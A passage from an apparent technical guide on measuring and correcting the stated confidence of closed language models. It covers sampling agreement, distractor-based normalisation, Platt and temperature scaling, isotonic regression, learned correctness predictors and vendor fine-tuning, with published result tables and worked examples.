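1. Send the same prompt several times in separate chats, with randomness on, and ask each time for an answer and a confidence.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Take the most common answer, and use its share of the replies as the confidence.
4. Optionally, give more weight to replies with higher stated confidence.

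Suppose five replies give A at 95%, A at 90%, B at 90%, A at 95% and C at 80%. Three of the five answers are A, so agreement is 0.60. The weighted version used by Xiong and colleagues divides the confidence behind A by the total confidence:

(95 + 90 + 95) / (95 + 90 + 90 + 95 + 80) = 280 / 450 = 0.62

The two scores are close because the stated confidences are close. The weighted score equals 1 whenever all five replies give A, even if each states only 50%. Dividing the summed confidence for A by 500, the total if every reply had stated 100%, would avoid this. It would give 0.50 for those five replies and 0.56 for the original example.

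Grouping answers is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but free-form questions need a judge to decide which answers match. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) used a much smaller model that estimates whether one statement implies another, and treated two answers as the same if the average probability of implication in the two directions exceeded 0.9. Measured agreement will be too low if the judge separates "Sugeno" from "Michio Sugeno", and too high if it merges two different dates, so the company should check some of the groups by hand.

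### Five samples on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xiong and colleagues compared one reply with five from GPT-3.5. They asked the model to give its reasoning first and set the temperature to 0.7 for the repeats. In the table, "One reply" means the confidence stated in a single reply.

| Task | ECE: one reply | ECE: agreement | ECE: weighted | AUROC: one reply | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
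| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.548 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| Dates | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.146 | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.688 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.159 | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.560 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| Average | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.560 | 0.730 | 0.745 |

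The gain in AUROC was largest in mathematics, probably because correct working leads to one number while mistakes lead to many. It was smallest on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no, so any two wrong replies to the same question match. Weighting mainly improved calibration. With five samples, agreement on the most common answer can only be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and the stated confidences fill in some of the values between.

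There are two other ways to produce variation. Adding misleading hints, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a random option, gave an average AUROC of 0.696. Paraphrasing the question gave 0.692 but raised the ECE on GSM8K to 0.352. Plain repetition discriminated best on average and is the simplest of the three.

On GPT-4, each of the five replies listed several guesses from most to least likely, which allowed a third way of combining the replies, the ranking method. It ignores the stated confidences and uses only the order of the guesses. It assigns the answers probabilities P that sum to 1, and assumes that a reply lists answer u ahead of answer v with probability P(u) / (P(u) + P(v)). It then chooses the values of P that make the observed orders most likely.

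| Task | ECE: agreement | ECE: weighted | ECE: ranking | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: weighted | AUROC: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.048 | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| Law | 0.211 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Dates | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| Sport | 0.134 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
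| Business ethics | 0.132 | 0.202 | 0.038 | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
| Average | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

Ranking had the best average calibration, while average discrimination was nearly the same for all three methods. (The paper gives the weighted score's average ECE as 0.148, but the six task figures it reports average 0.115.) The weighted score had the highest AUROC on five of the six tasks but fell below chance on mathematics, where plain agreement did well. Xiong and colleagues recommend ranking when the exact probability matters and weighting when the aim is to find errors. The mathematics result is a good reason to compare weighted and unweighted scores on labelled questions before choosing, since both can be calculated from the same replies.

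### Fifty samples on newer models

Wang and colleagues tested agreement on five newer commercial models with free-form questions from SimpleQA, *Humanity's Last Exam* and PopQA, a set about lesser-known people and things. They drew 50 replies per question, or more than 200,000 from GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA alone, and used GPT-5.4 to group the replies by meaning. For comparison, they averaged the confidences stated in the same 50 replies, counting a missing confidence as 100%.

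They calculated agreement in two ways. The same-sample score, which is the usual one, is the share of all 50 replies that give the most common answer. The held-out score is the share of one half of the replies that give the most common answer from the other half, averaged over ten random splits.

The same-sample score tends to be too high because it uses the same replies to choose the most common answer and to measure that answer's share. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. One will usually appear more often by chance, so the most common answer's share averages 69% with five samples, 62% with ten and 56% with 50. The held-out score averages 50% regardless of the number of samples, because it measures the chosen answer's share on replies that weren't used to choose it. On questions with one dominant answer, the two scores are almost equal.

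The table gives the ECE of stated confidence and of held-out agreement, with ten equal-width bins:

| Model | SimpleQA: stated | SimpleQA: agreement | Humanity's Last Exam: stated | Humanity's Last Exam: agreement | PopQA: stated | PopQA: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.179 | 0.680 | 0.452 | 0.376 | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.203 | 0.345 | 0.456 | 0.440 | 0.277 | 0.389 |
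| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.377 | 0.172 | 0.792 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.606 | 0.349 | 0.732 | 0.584 | 0.431 | 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 0.602 | 0.512 | 0.814 | 0.675 | 0.472 | 0.474 |

Held-out agreement had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral Large on PopQA, where the two were practically tied. Claude's most common answer on SimpleQA made up 83.5% of its replies on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. Its stated confidence was lower and therefore closer to its accuracy.

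The choice between the two agreement scores mattered much less. The same-sample ECE was higher in all 15 combinations, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. On questions whose two leading answers were less than 14 points apart, the difference was about 0.05 in most of the combinations that could be measured. Some of the held-out score's advantage comes from being lower, which reduces ECE whenever a model is overconfident. With five samples, halving the replies leaves too few to be useful. A company is better off keeping the number of samples fixed and removing the bias with a correction fitted on labelled questions.

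Agreement was still badly calibrated on these hard questions. Pooled over the five models, the held-out score had an ECE of 0.311 on SimpleQA, 0.542 on *Humanity's Last Exam* and 0.334 on PopQA. Stated confidence had higher ECEs of 0.458, 0.690 and 0.382, respectively. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't show which signal is better for finding errors.

### Rating the alternatives

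Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose a different test for repeated mistakes. They argue that a model that knows little about a topic tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that a certain actor was born in 1980 and, in another chat, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. If the model is equally ready to accept the alternatives to its answer, its confidence is little evidence that the answer is correct.

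Their method has the model produce plausible alternatives, called distractors, and rate each one in a separate request. It then divides the confidence in the answer by the total:

normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the answer and cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i. The weight uᵢ is smaller for distractors that repeat one another, and the weight dᵢ is close to zero for those that do not contradict the answer. The same small model that groups answers supplies both weights. Taking the maximum with 1 ensures that the method never raises a confidence. The final score is the average of this normalized confidence and ordinary agreement, each of which uses half the budget.

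In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 2 and stated 100% confidence. Asked separately about each of the other nine numbers from 1 to 10, it stated 100% for seven of them, including the correct answer, 3, and 80% for the other two. The weighted total was 9.56, so the normalized confidence in 2 was only 0.10.

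The separate requests are essential because a model that rates all the candidates in one reply, as in the prompts that ask for several guesses, can make its numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency.

The full method needs logprobs in two places. It rates a claim by asking whether it is correct and comparing the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and it finds distractors by continuing from the likeliest alternative tokens in the model's answer. A text-only version asks for a percentage instead and gets the distractors from a prompt for a list of candidate answers. Computing agreement needs no logprobs. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested both versions on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 86 of which they dropped because Gemini returned no answer:

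| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: Brier | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: Brier | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.566 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.748 |
| Distractors, text only | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.697 |
| Distractors, with logprobs | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.174 | 0.762 |
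| Token probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.177 | 0.773 |

Without logprobs, the method improved calibration over plain agreement but made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.605, and its Brier score hardly changed. The Tunisian example suggests a reason, since GPT-4.1 stated 80% or 100% for every distractor, while the token-probability version's values for a similar set ranged from 0.12 to 0.90.

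Plain agreement is therefore the better choice for a company with labelled questions. The full version is more attractive, but it requires logprobs. When those are available, the probability of the answer itself separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than the full version on both models, and it takes only one call.

### What the extra calls buy

The first few repeats help the most. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Combining stated confidence with agreement from just two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average. This combination also beat either signal alone, even when that signal used many more samples. Agreement alone started out worse than stated confidence and remained worse with moderate sampling, the opposite of the result on GPT-3.5. Two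 replies can only match or differ, so stated confidence is needed to rank questions within the matching and differing groups.

The next table shows the gains alongside the number of calls. The baseline is one reply with a stated confidence for GPT-3.5 and one reply with ten guesses for GPT-4.1, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Extra calls per question | Gain in AUROC | Gain per extra call |
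|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples, both signals, reasoning models | 1 | Up to 0.12 | Up to 0.12 |
| Five samples, agreement, GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Five samples, weighted, GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Ten samples, agreement, GPT-4.1 | About 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Distractors, text only, GPT-4.1 | About 12 | −0.03 | None |

The distractor method needs an answer, five further samples, a list of candidates and six separate ratings, or about 13 calls. On the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the full version took 32% more computation than ten-sample agreement. Measuring agreement across 100 samples instead of ten barely improved the results and did not close the gap with the distractor method, which suggests that the ratings add information that repeated sampling does not. But the comparison used token probabilities, so it is weak evidence about the text-only version.

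Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 misleading hints and varied the number of replies from 1 to 13. They likewise found diminishing returns. More replies improved AUROC, but the number that gave the best ECE depended on the task and was about four for business ethics.

Asking several times can also make the answers more accurate. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most common of ten GPT-3.5 answers was right 2 to 4 percentage points more often than a single answer given with a stated confidence. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by over 4 points on TruthfulQA but changed by less than a point on the other three question sets.

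A company can save money by repeating only the questions where the result could change what it does. Suppose staff already check every answer with a stated confidence below 95%, and 60 out of 100 answers are at or above that level. Repeating only those 60 questions four times takes 240 extra calls instead of 400. Free-form answers cost more because they must be grouped before agreement can be measured. For a model that reasons at length before replying, two samples with stated confidences are a sensible first trial.

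### Long answers, repetitive models and fixed temperatures

Two long answers almost never match, so agreement has to be measured claim by claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had models write short biographies, split each one into claims and checked whether other sampled biographies supported each claim. One paragraph about a Korean actor yielded 26 claims, so checking it against five other biographies would take 130 judgements. On biographies of 183 people, agreement gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.162 and an AUROC of 0.771. Adding distractors cut the ECE to 0.076 but barely changed the AUROC, at 0.767. They ran this test on only two small open-weight models because of the cost of grading.

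Agreement is also of little use if the model's answers hardly vary. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly each kind of confidence was spread across the bins of a calibration plot. On all four of their multiple-choice sets, agreement over ten samples was more evenly spread than stated confidence for GPT-3.5, but less evenly spread for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's evenness scores were 0.22 to 0.54 for agreement and 0.60 to 0.71 for stated confidence. This may be why its stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement on three of those sets. A company can check for the problem in a small trial by counting the questions on which all five answers match. If the answers match on nearly every question, and many of them are wrong, further repeats will not help.

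A low temperature makes this problem worse. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%. At a temperature of 1, the first answer will appear in about 70% of samples. At 0.7 its share rises to 77%, and at 0.2 to 99%. At zero, the samples will agree fully on almost every question, even when the answer is wrong.

Like GPT-6 Astra, some other models don't let users set the temperature. A request to GPT-5 mini with a temperature of 0.2 returned an error that the model supports only the default of 1, according to a user who quotes the error in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and the related sampling settings as ignored for Claude Opus 4.7.

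A fixed temperature of 1 isn't necessarily a problem, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin chose that value for their own samples. But if the model repeats itself too much, the company can't raise the temperature and would have to vary the prompt instead, using paraphrases, misleading hints or the cautious and confident instructions from *SteerConf*. Agreement scores from different temperatures or prompts aren't interchangeable, so changing either requires a new test on labelled questions.

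## Correcting the numbers with labelled examples

GPT-4o gave a confidence of 95% for 60 of the company's 100 answers, and 48 of those 60 (80%) were right. The company can't change what the model writes, but the company's software can replace every 95% with 80% before anyone sees it. This correction, called recalibration, needs only the model's replies, a set of questions with known answers, and a rule that turns each stated confidence into a corrected one.

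### Three rules

The most direct rule replaces each stated value v with the accuracy the company measured at that value:

g(v) = right answers at v / all answers at v

Statisticians call this histogram binning, because confidences that vary finely have to be grouped into bins first. Isotonic regression is a related method in which the corrected value never falls as the stated value rises. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) explains that this method finds the best non-decreasing step function by merging neighbouring values when the higher one has the lower accuracy.

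Platt scaling fits a smooth logistic curve instead. It takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), stretches or shrinks it by a factor a, shifts it by a constant c, and converts the result back into a probability:

g(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + c)))

The usual way to choose a and c is to minimise the log loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened).

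The simplest rule has a single parameter, b:

g(p) = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

This is the logistic curve with c fixed at zero. Many papers call it temperature scaling, with b equal to 1/T for a temperature T. A b below 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and a b above 1 moves it away. With b = 0.5, the rule takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, whose square root is 4.36 to 1, or 81%. The same rule changes 90% to 75% and 60% to 55%.

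The table shows the rules applied to the company's test. The best-fitting logistic curve for these answers has a = 0.59 and c = −0.54, and the best single parameter is b = 0.39.

| | As stated | Measured accuracy | Logistic curve | One parameter, b = 0.5 | One parameter, b = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answers | 95% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| 30 answers | 90% | 60% | 68% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 answers | 60% | 50% | 43% | 55% | 54% |
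| ECE | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.2345 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All the rules remove most of the error that correction can remove, and which one is used matters less than whether the numbers are corrected at all. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports the same on real data, where replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

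The measured-accuracy rule copies each group's accuracy, so its ECE is always zero on the answers used to measure those accuracies. The zero in the table is therefore not evidence that the rule works. Suppose GPT-4o's long-run accuracies are 80%, 60% and 50%, and the company fits the rule on a fresh 100 answers. The measured accuracies would differ from these values by chance, and the rule's true ECE would average about 0.06. Its Brier score on new questions would average about 0.20, not 0.193.

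To measure fairly how well the rule works, the company has to fit it on some questions and score it on others. If it has few labelled examples, it can divide them into five parts, fit the rule on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. All replies to the same question should stay in the same part.

### What a rule cannot change

AUROC stays at 0.64 throughout the table because every rule keeps the confidences in the same order and leaves tied answers tied. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing rule leaves AUROC unchanged on any set of questions.

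Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the Brier score into three parts: pure chance, information about the answer that is missing from the confidence, and error in the confidence numbers themselves. Recalibration can reduce only the third. In their example, a model gives every answer 90% confidence, but 80% of the answers are right, and the wrong ones all confuse minutes with hours. Changing 90% to 80% lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and makes the calibration perfect, but anyone who read the questions could still predict which answers are wrong.

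A rule can affect discrimination if it merges or reorders values. The model that was right on all 20 answers at 90% confidence and on 17 of 20 at 95% has an AUROC of 0.23, because every wrong answer has the higher confidence. Isotonic regression would merge the two values at 92.5% and raise AUROC to 0.5. The measured-accuracy rule would swap them, to 100% and 85%, and raise it to 0.77. But the swap is based on only three errors, so the reversal could easily be chance.

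Recent results on commercial models show both the benefit and the limit. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, corrected stated confidences on 1,953 replies to hard questions from GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.610 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.232 | 0.610 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.644 |

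Platt scaling removed almost nine-tenths of the calibration error but did not change AUROC. The models got about 52% of these questions right, so a constant confidence of 52% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The corrected confidences were only slightly more useful than that constant.

### Where one parameter fails

The one-parameter rule cannot change a stated confidence of 100%. If p is 1, then 1 − p is 0, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 for every positive b. This matters for models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang found that only 79% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence were right.

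Software usually avoids the problem by changing 100% to a number just below it, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Afrin and Shihab use 99.9999%. To bring that down to 79%, b would have to be about 0.1, which would also turn 95% into 57%. With 99% as the substitute, b would be 0.29, and 95% would become 70%. Platt scaling on the log odds has the same weakness, though its constant c helps. It is safer to replace 100% with the measured accuracy of the answers given that confidence, or to fit the logistic curve to p itself, which is never infinite, instead of its log odds.

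The rule also can't take a confidence from above 50% to below it. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly, so if it stated 90% throughout, even the strongest scaling would leave it overconfident by about 12 points. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows the effect on small open-weight models. Its experiment fitted each rule on half of the stated confidences and measured ECE on the other half:

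| Rule | Llama-3.2-3B: PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B: NQOpen | Qwen2.5-3B: NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as stated) | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.176 |
| One parameter | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.033 | 0.232 |

An error of 0.302 on PopQA would be expected if Llama was right about 20% of the time and the rule had pulled every confidence down to 50% but could lower them no further. Platt scaling, which has a constant that can shift the whole curve, nearly eliminated the error. On MMLU, where the original error was much smaller, one parameter was enough. Surprisingly, histogram binning increased the error there.

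### Probabilities over several options

Some prompts ask for a probability for every option, such as 80% sadness, 10% joy and 10% anger. Temperature scaling was designed for this kind of output, but inside a neural network, where it works on logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it produces probabilities. The softmax function turns K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

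A temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. A closed model that states its probabilities in text provides no logits. Putting the stated probabilities into the formula instead applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities, which flattens them badly. With τ = 1 and K options, no result can exceed e / (K − 1 + e), where e is about 2.718. A stated certainty of 100% becomes 73% with two options, 40% with five and 4% with sixty.

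Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, found that the mistake also makes the fitted temperature misleading. Claude 2 was overconfident when it labelled film reviews as positive or negative, so the right temperature was above 1. But applying softmax to its stated probabilities flattened them, and the fit had to undo this, so the best temperature came out at 0.31, as if the model had been underconfident.

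Their remedy is to turn each probability back into an approximate logit by taking its logarithm, and only then to divide by τ and apply softmax. The true logits could differ from ln pᵢ by a constant, but the constant cancels out, so the result is:

gᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

With two options, this is the one-parameter rule with b = 1/τ. It also rescales probabilities that don't add up to 1, as often happens when there are many options. When Mixtral, an open-weight model, had to choose among 60 intents for a voice assistant, its probabilities added up to 1 for only 58% of requests.

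The table shows the ECE before and after this correction, with the temperature fitted on 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples:

| Model | Film reviews, 2 options | Emotions, 6 options | Voice requests, 60 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 3.7% → 3.1% | 7.1% → 3.3% | 14.5% → 7.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.2% → 1.0% | 7.8% → 3.9% | 11.1% → 7.8% |
| Mixtral | 3.4% → 1.8% | 16.9% → 4.9% | 15.3% → 10.0% |

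Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on the film reviews, so its fitted temperature was below 1, at 0.64. On the emotions, the correction lowered its ECE but raised its log loss from 2.11 to 2.30. Options with a stated probability of zero stay at zero, for the same reason that 100% stays at 100%.

Scaling a full set of probabilities can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, unlike scaling a single number. Suppose the answers to two questions both have 60% confidence. For the first, the remaining 40% is on a single rival, and for the second, it is spread evenly over four. With a temperature of τ = 2, the first answer's confidence falls to 55% and the second's to 38%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* illustrates this with decisions among 11 or more options. The median confidence was 0.999 before temperature scaling, and afterwards the middle 80% of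 items ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. A company that asks for every option's probability should therefore save them all.

### Predictors that read the reply

A correction that uses only the stated confidence can't distinguish between two answers that are both given at 95%. One way to distinguish them is to train a second, smaller model that reads the question and the reply and predicts whether the reply is right. The company owns this predictor, so the method works even though the main model is closed.

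Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, built such a predictor, called APRICOT. They put about 12,000 questions to the main model, graded its answers, and used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, to group questions on similar topics. They then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict the main model's accuracy on each question's group. A variant predicted simply right or wrong. The results for GPT-3.5 cover TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about a passage of text:

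| Confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: Brier | TriviaQA: AUROC | CoQA: ECE | CoQA: Brier | CoQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| APRICOT, right or wrong | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| APRICOT, group accuracy | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

On CoQA, the predictor improved calibration and discrimination far more than any rule for adjusting the stated confidence could have. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated confidence was already well calibrated, and the predictor improved the Brier score only slightly. The predictor performed fairly well even when it saw only the question, so part of its skill is recognising which kinds of question GPT-3.5 gets wrong.

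Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, added agreement among several models as a signal. Their predictor, Calib-n, takes the answers that a group of models give to the same question and outputs a confidence for each. If the models disagree, at least one must be wrong. The researchers tested 12 open-weight models in two groups, seven small and five large, and trained on about 2,000 questions from most of their datasets. The table shows the large models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a prompt that asked for a confidence. "Scaled" means after one-parameter scaling.

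| Model | Error: stated | Error: scaled | Error: Calib-n | AUROC: stated | AUROC: Calib-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.512 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.685 | 0.648 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.406 | 0.084 | 0.058 | 0.698 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.435 | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.711 | 0.656 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.433 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.734 | 0.635 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.472 | 0.167 | 0.082 | 0.655 | 0.619 |

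Calib-n was much better calibrated than the raw stated confidence, but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all five models. The same was true of APRICOT, which Xia and colleagues ran for comparison. Scaling the stated confidence with a company's own labels would close much of the calibration gap and preserve its advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all their tests, the version that performed best most often used a single model's answers and a training loss that concentrates on hard examples, which weakens the case for using several models. For a closed model, the multi-model version would also add a call to every other model in the group for each question.

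Hayes and colleagues compared recalibrated confidences with *Pinocchio*, a predictor that performs better because it was trained on more data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on 32,419 graded replies from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. On the same 1,953 replies, *Pinocchio* had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for recalibrated confidences. It also worked on 13 models absent from its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.814 across them and 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra.

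Some of that advantage comes from telling hard questions from easy ones across 20 benchmarks. Within a single benchmark, the AUROC averaged 0.793, and it was only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Hayes and colleagues compared right and wrong replies to the same question, the AUROC was 0.726. That is well above chance, so the predictor must be using information in the reply itself. The predictor also took the benchmark and model names as inputs, and without them its overall AUROC fell to 0.813.

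The predictor's own probabilities also need correcting. Its ECE was 0.107, three times that of stated confidence after Platt scaling. On four unseen open-weight models, its average ECE was 0.259. Recalibrating with 100 labelled examples reduced this to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression. A company could therefore use the published predictor as it is and recalibrate it with its own labelled examples.

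### Fine-tuning through the vendor

Another option is to train the closed model itself through the vendor's fine-tuning service. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's service, which is now closing.

They asked each training question ten times and measured how often the answers agreed. The confidence the model should state was then set to its accuracy at that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of 35%. They added random noise of up to 5 points so that the model wouldn't learn a few fixed values. The training sets had 2,000 questions each for MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 for TriviaQA.

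| Test questions | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA, medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench, law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For the first three rows, the model trained on other questions from the same set. For the last three, it trained on all three of those sets and had seen no questions like those in the test. Accuracy hardly changed. The rise in AUROC means the model learned to capture in one number some of the information that ten samples would have given, so each new question needs only one call.

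The errors before training look worse than they would in ordinary use because Steyvers and colleagues discarded many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which lowered the accuracy. They did this in both the training and the test data for the first three sets. A model trained on such a hard mix of questions may learn to state too little confidence elsewhere, which could explain why calibration on TruthfulQA got worse.

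In a further experiment, the training targets were the raw agreement levels, uncorrected by the labels. AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 0.23 to 0.37 instead of 0.04 to 0.08, so the discrimination came from agreement and the calibration from the labels. A company can get both without fine-tuning by measuring agreement on each question and recalibrating it, though it has to pay for the repeated queries.

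In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models with a loss based on proper scoring rules, which needs no target confidences. They report that the benefit extends to GPT-4o, but the training requires a model that the user can fine-tune.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A rule describes only the model and mixture of questions it was fitted on. Suppose the company fits the measured-accuracy rule on its 100 answers and then applies it to harder enquiries. GPT-4o states 95%, 90% and 60% as often as before, but is now right on 60%, 40% and 30% of those answers. The rule still gives 80%, 60% and 50%, so every corrected confidence is 20 points too high. The resulting ECE of 0.20 is about half the uncorrected 0.39, but about the same as the company's ECE on the original questions before any correction.

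The rule can also make calibration worse. If GPT-4o were right 95%, 90% and 60% of the time on easier enquiries, its stated confidences would match its accuracy exactly, and applying the rule would raise the ECE from 0 to 0.19. This is a real risk because Michael and colleagues measured underconfidence on easy questions.

Afrin and Shihab tested how often corrections still work after such a change. Thirteen models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and twelve small open-weight models, stated the probability that another model's answer was right. The answers came from eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. The researchers fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for one-parameter scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Each task had only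 40 items, so the result for any single transfer is noisy, but the difference between the two averages is large.

In these tests, the size of the change in accuracy was a poor guide to whether a company's rule still worked. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also construct two new tasks with the same stated confidences and the same change in accuracy, where the old rule is perfect on one and has a calibration error of 0.5 on the other. Whether the rule still works depends on how accurate the model is at each confidence level, which can't be determined from overall accuracy.

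Transfer may also work better in one direction than the other, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found with token probabilities on mathematics questions.

Dey and colleagues suggest using a predictor when labels for the new questions are unavailable. The predictor learns from the old labelled questions to estimate the chance that each new answer is right, and the company fits an isotonic rule to those estimates. The predictor's mistakes don't affect the rule if they average out at each confidence level. But if the predictor is 10 points too optimistic about hard questions, the rule will be too, however many unlabelled questions the company adds. A few real labels from the new questions protect better against this error, and the company can also use them to check whether the new rule beats the old numbers.

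### How many labels each rule needs

With 100 labels, the corrected values are still rough. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the company's test, in percentage points:

| Stated confidence | Measured accuracy | Logistic curve | One parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (60 answers) | ±10 | ±10 | ±9 |
| 90% (30 answers) | ±17 | ±10 | ±8 |
| 60% (10 answers) | ±26 | ±26 | ±2 |

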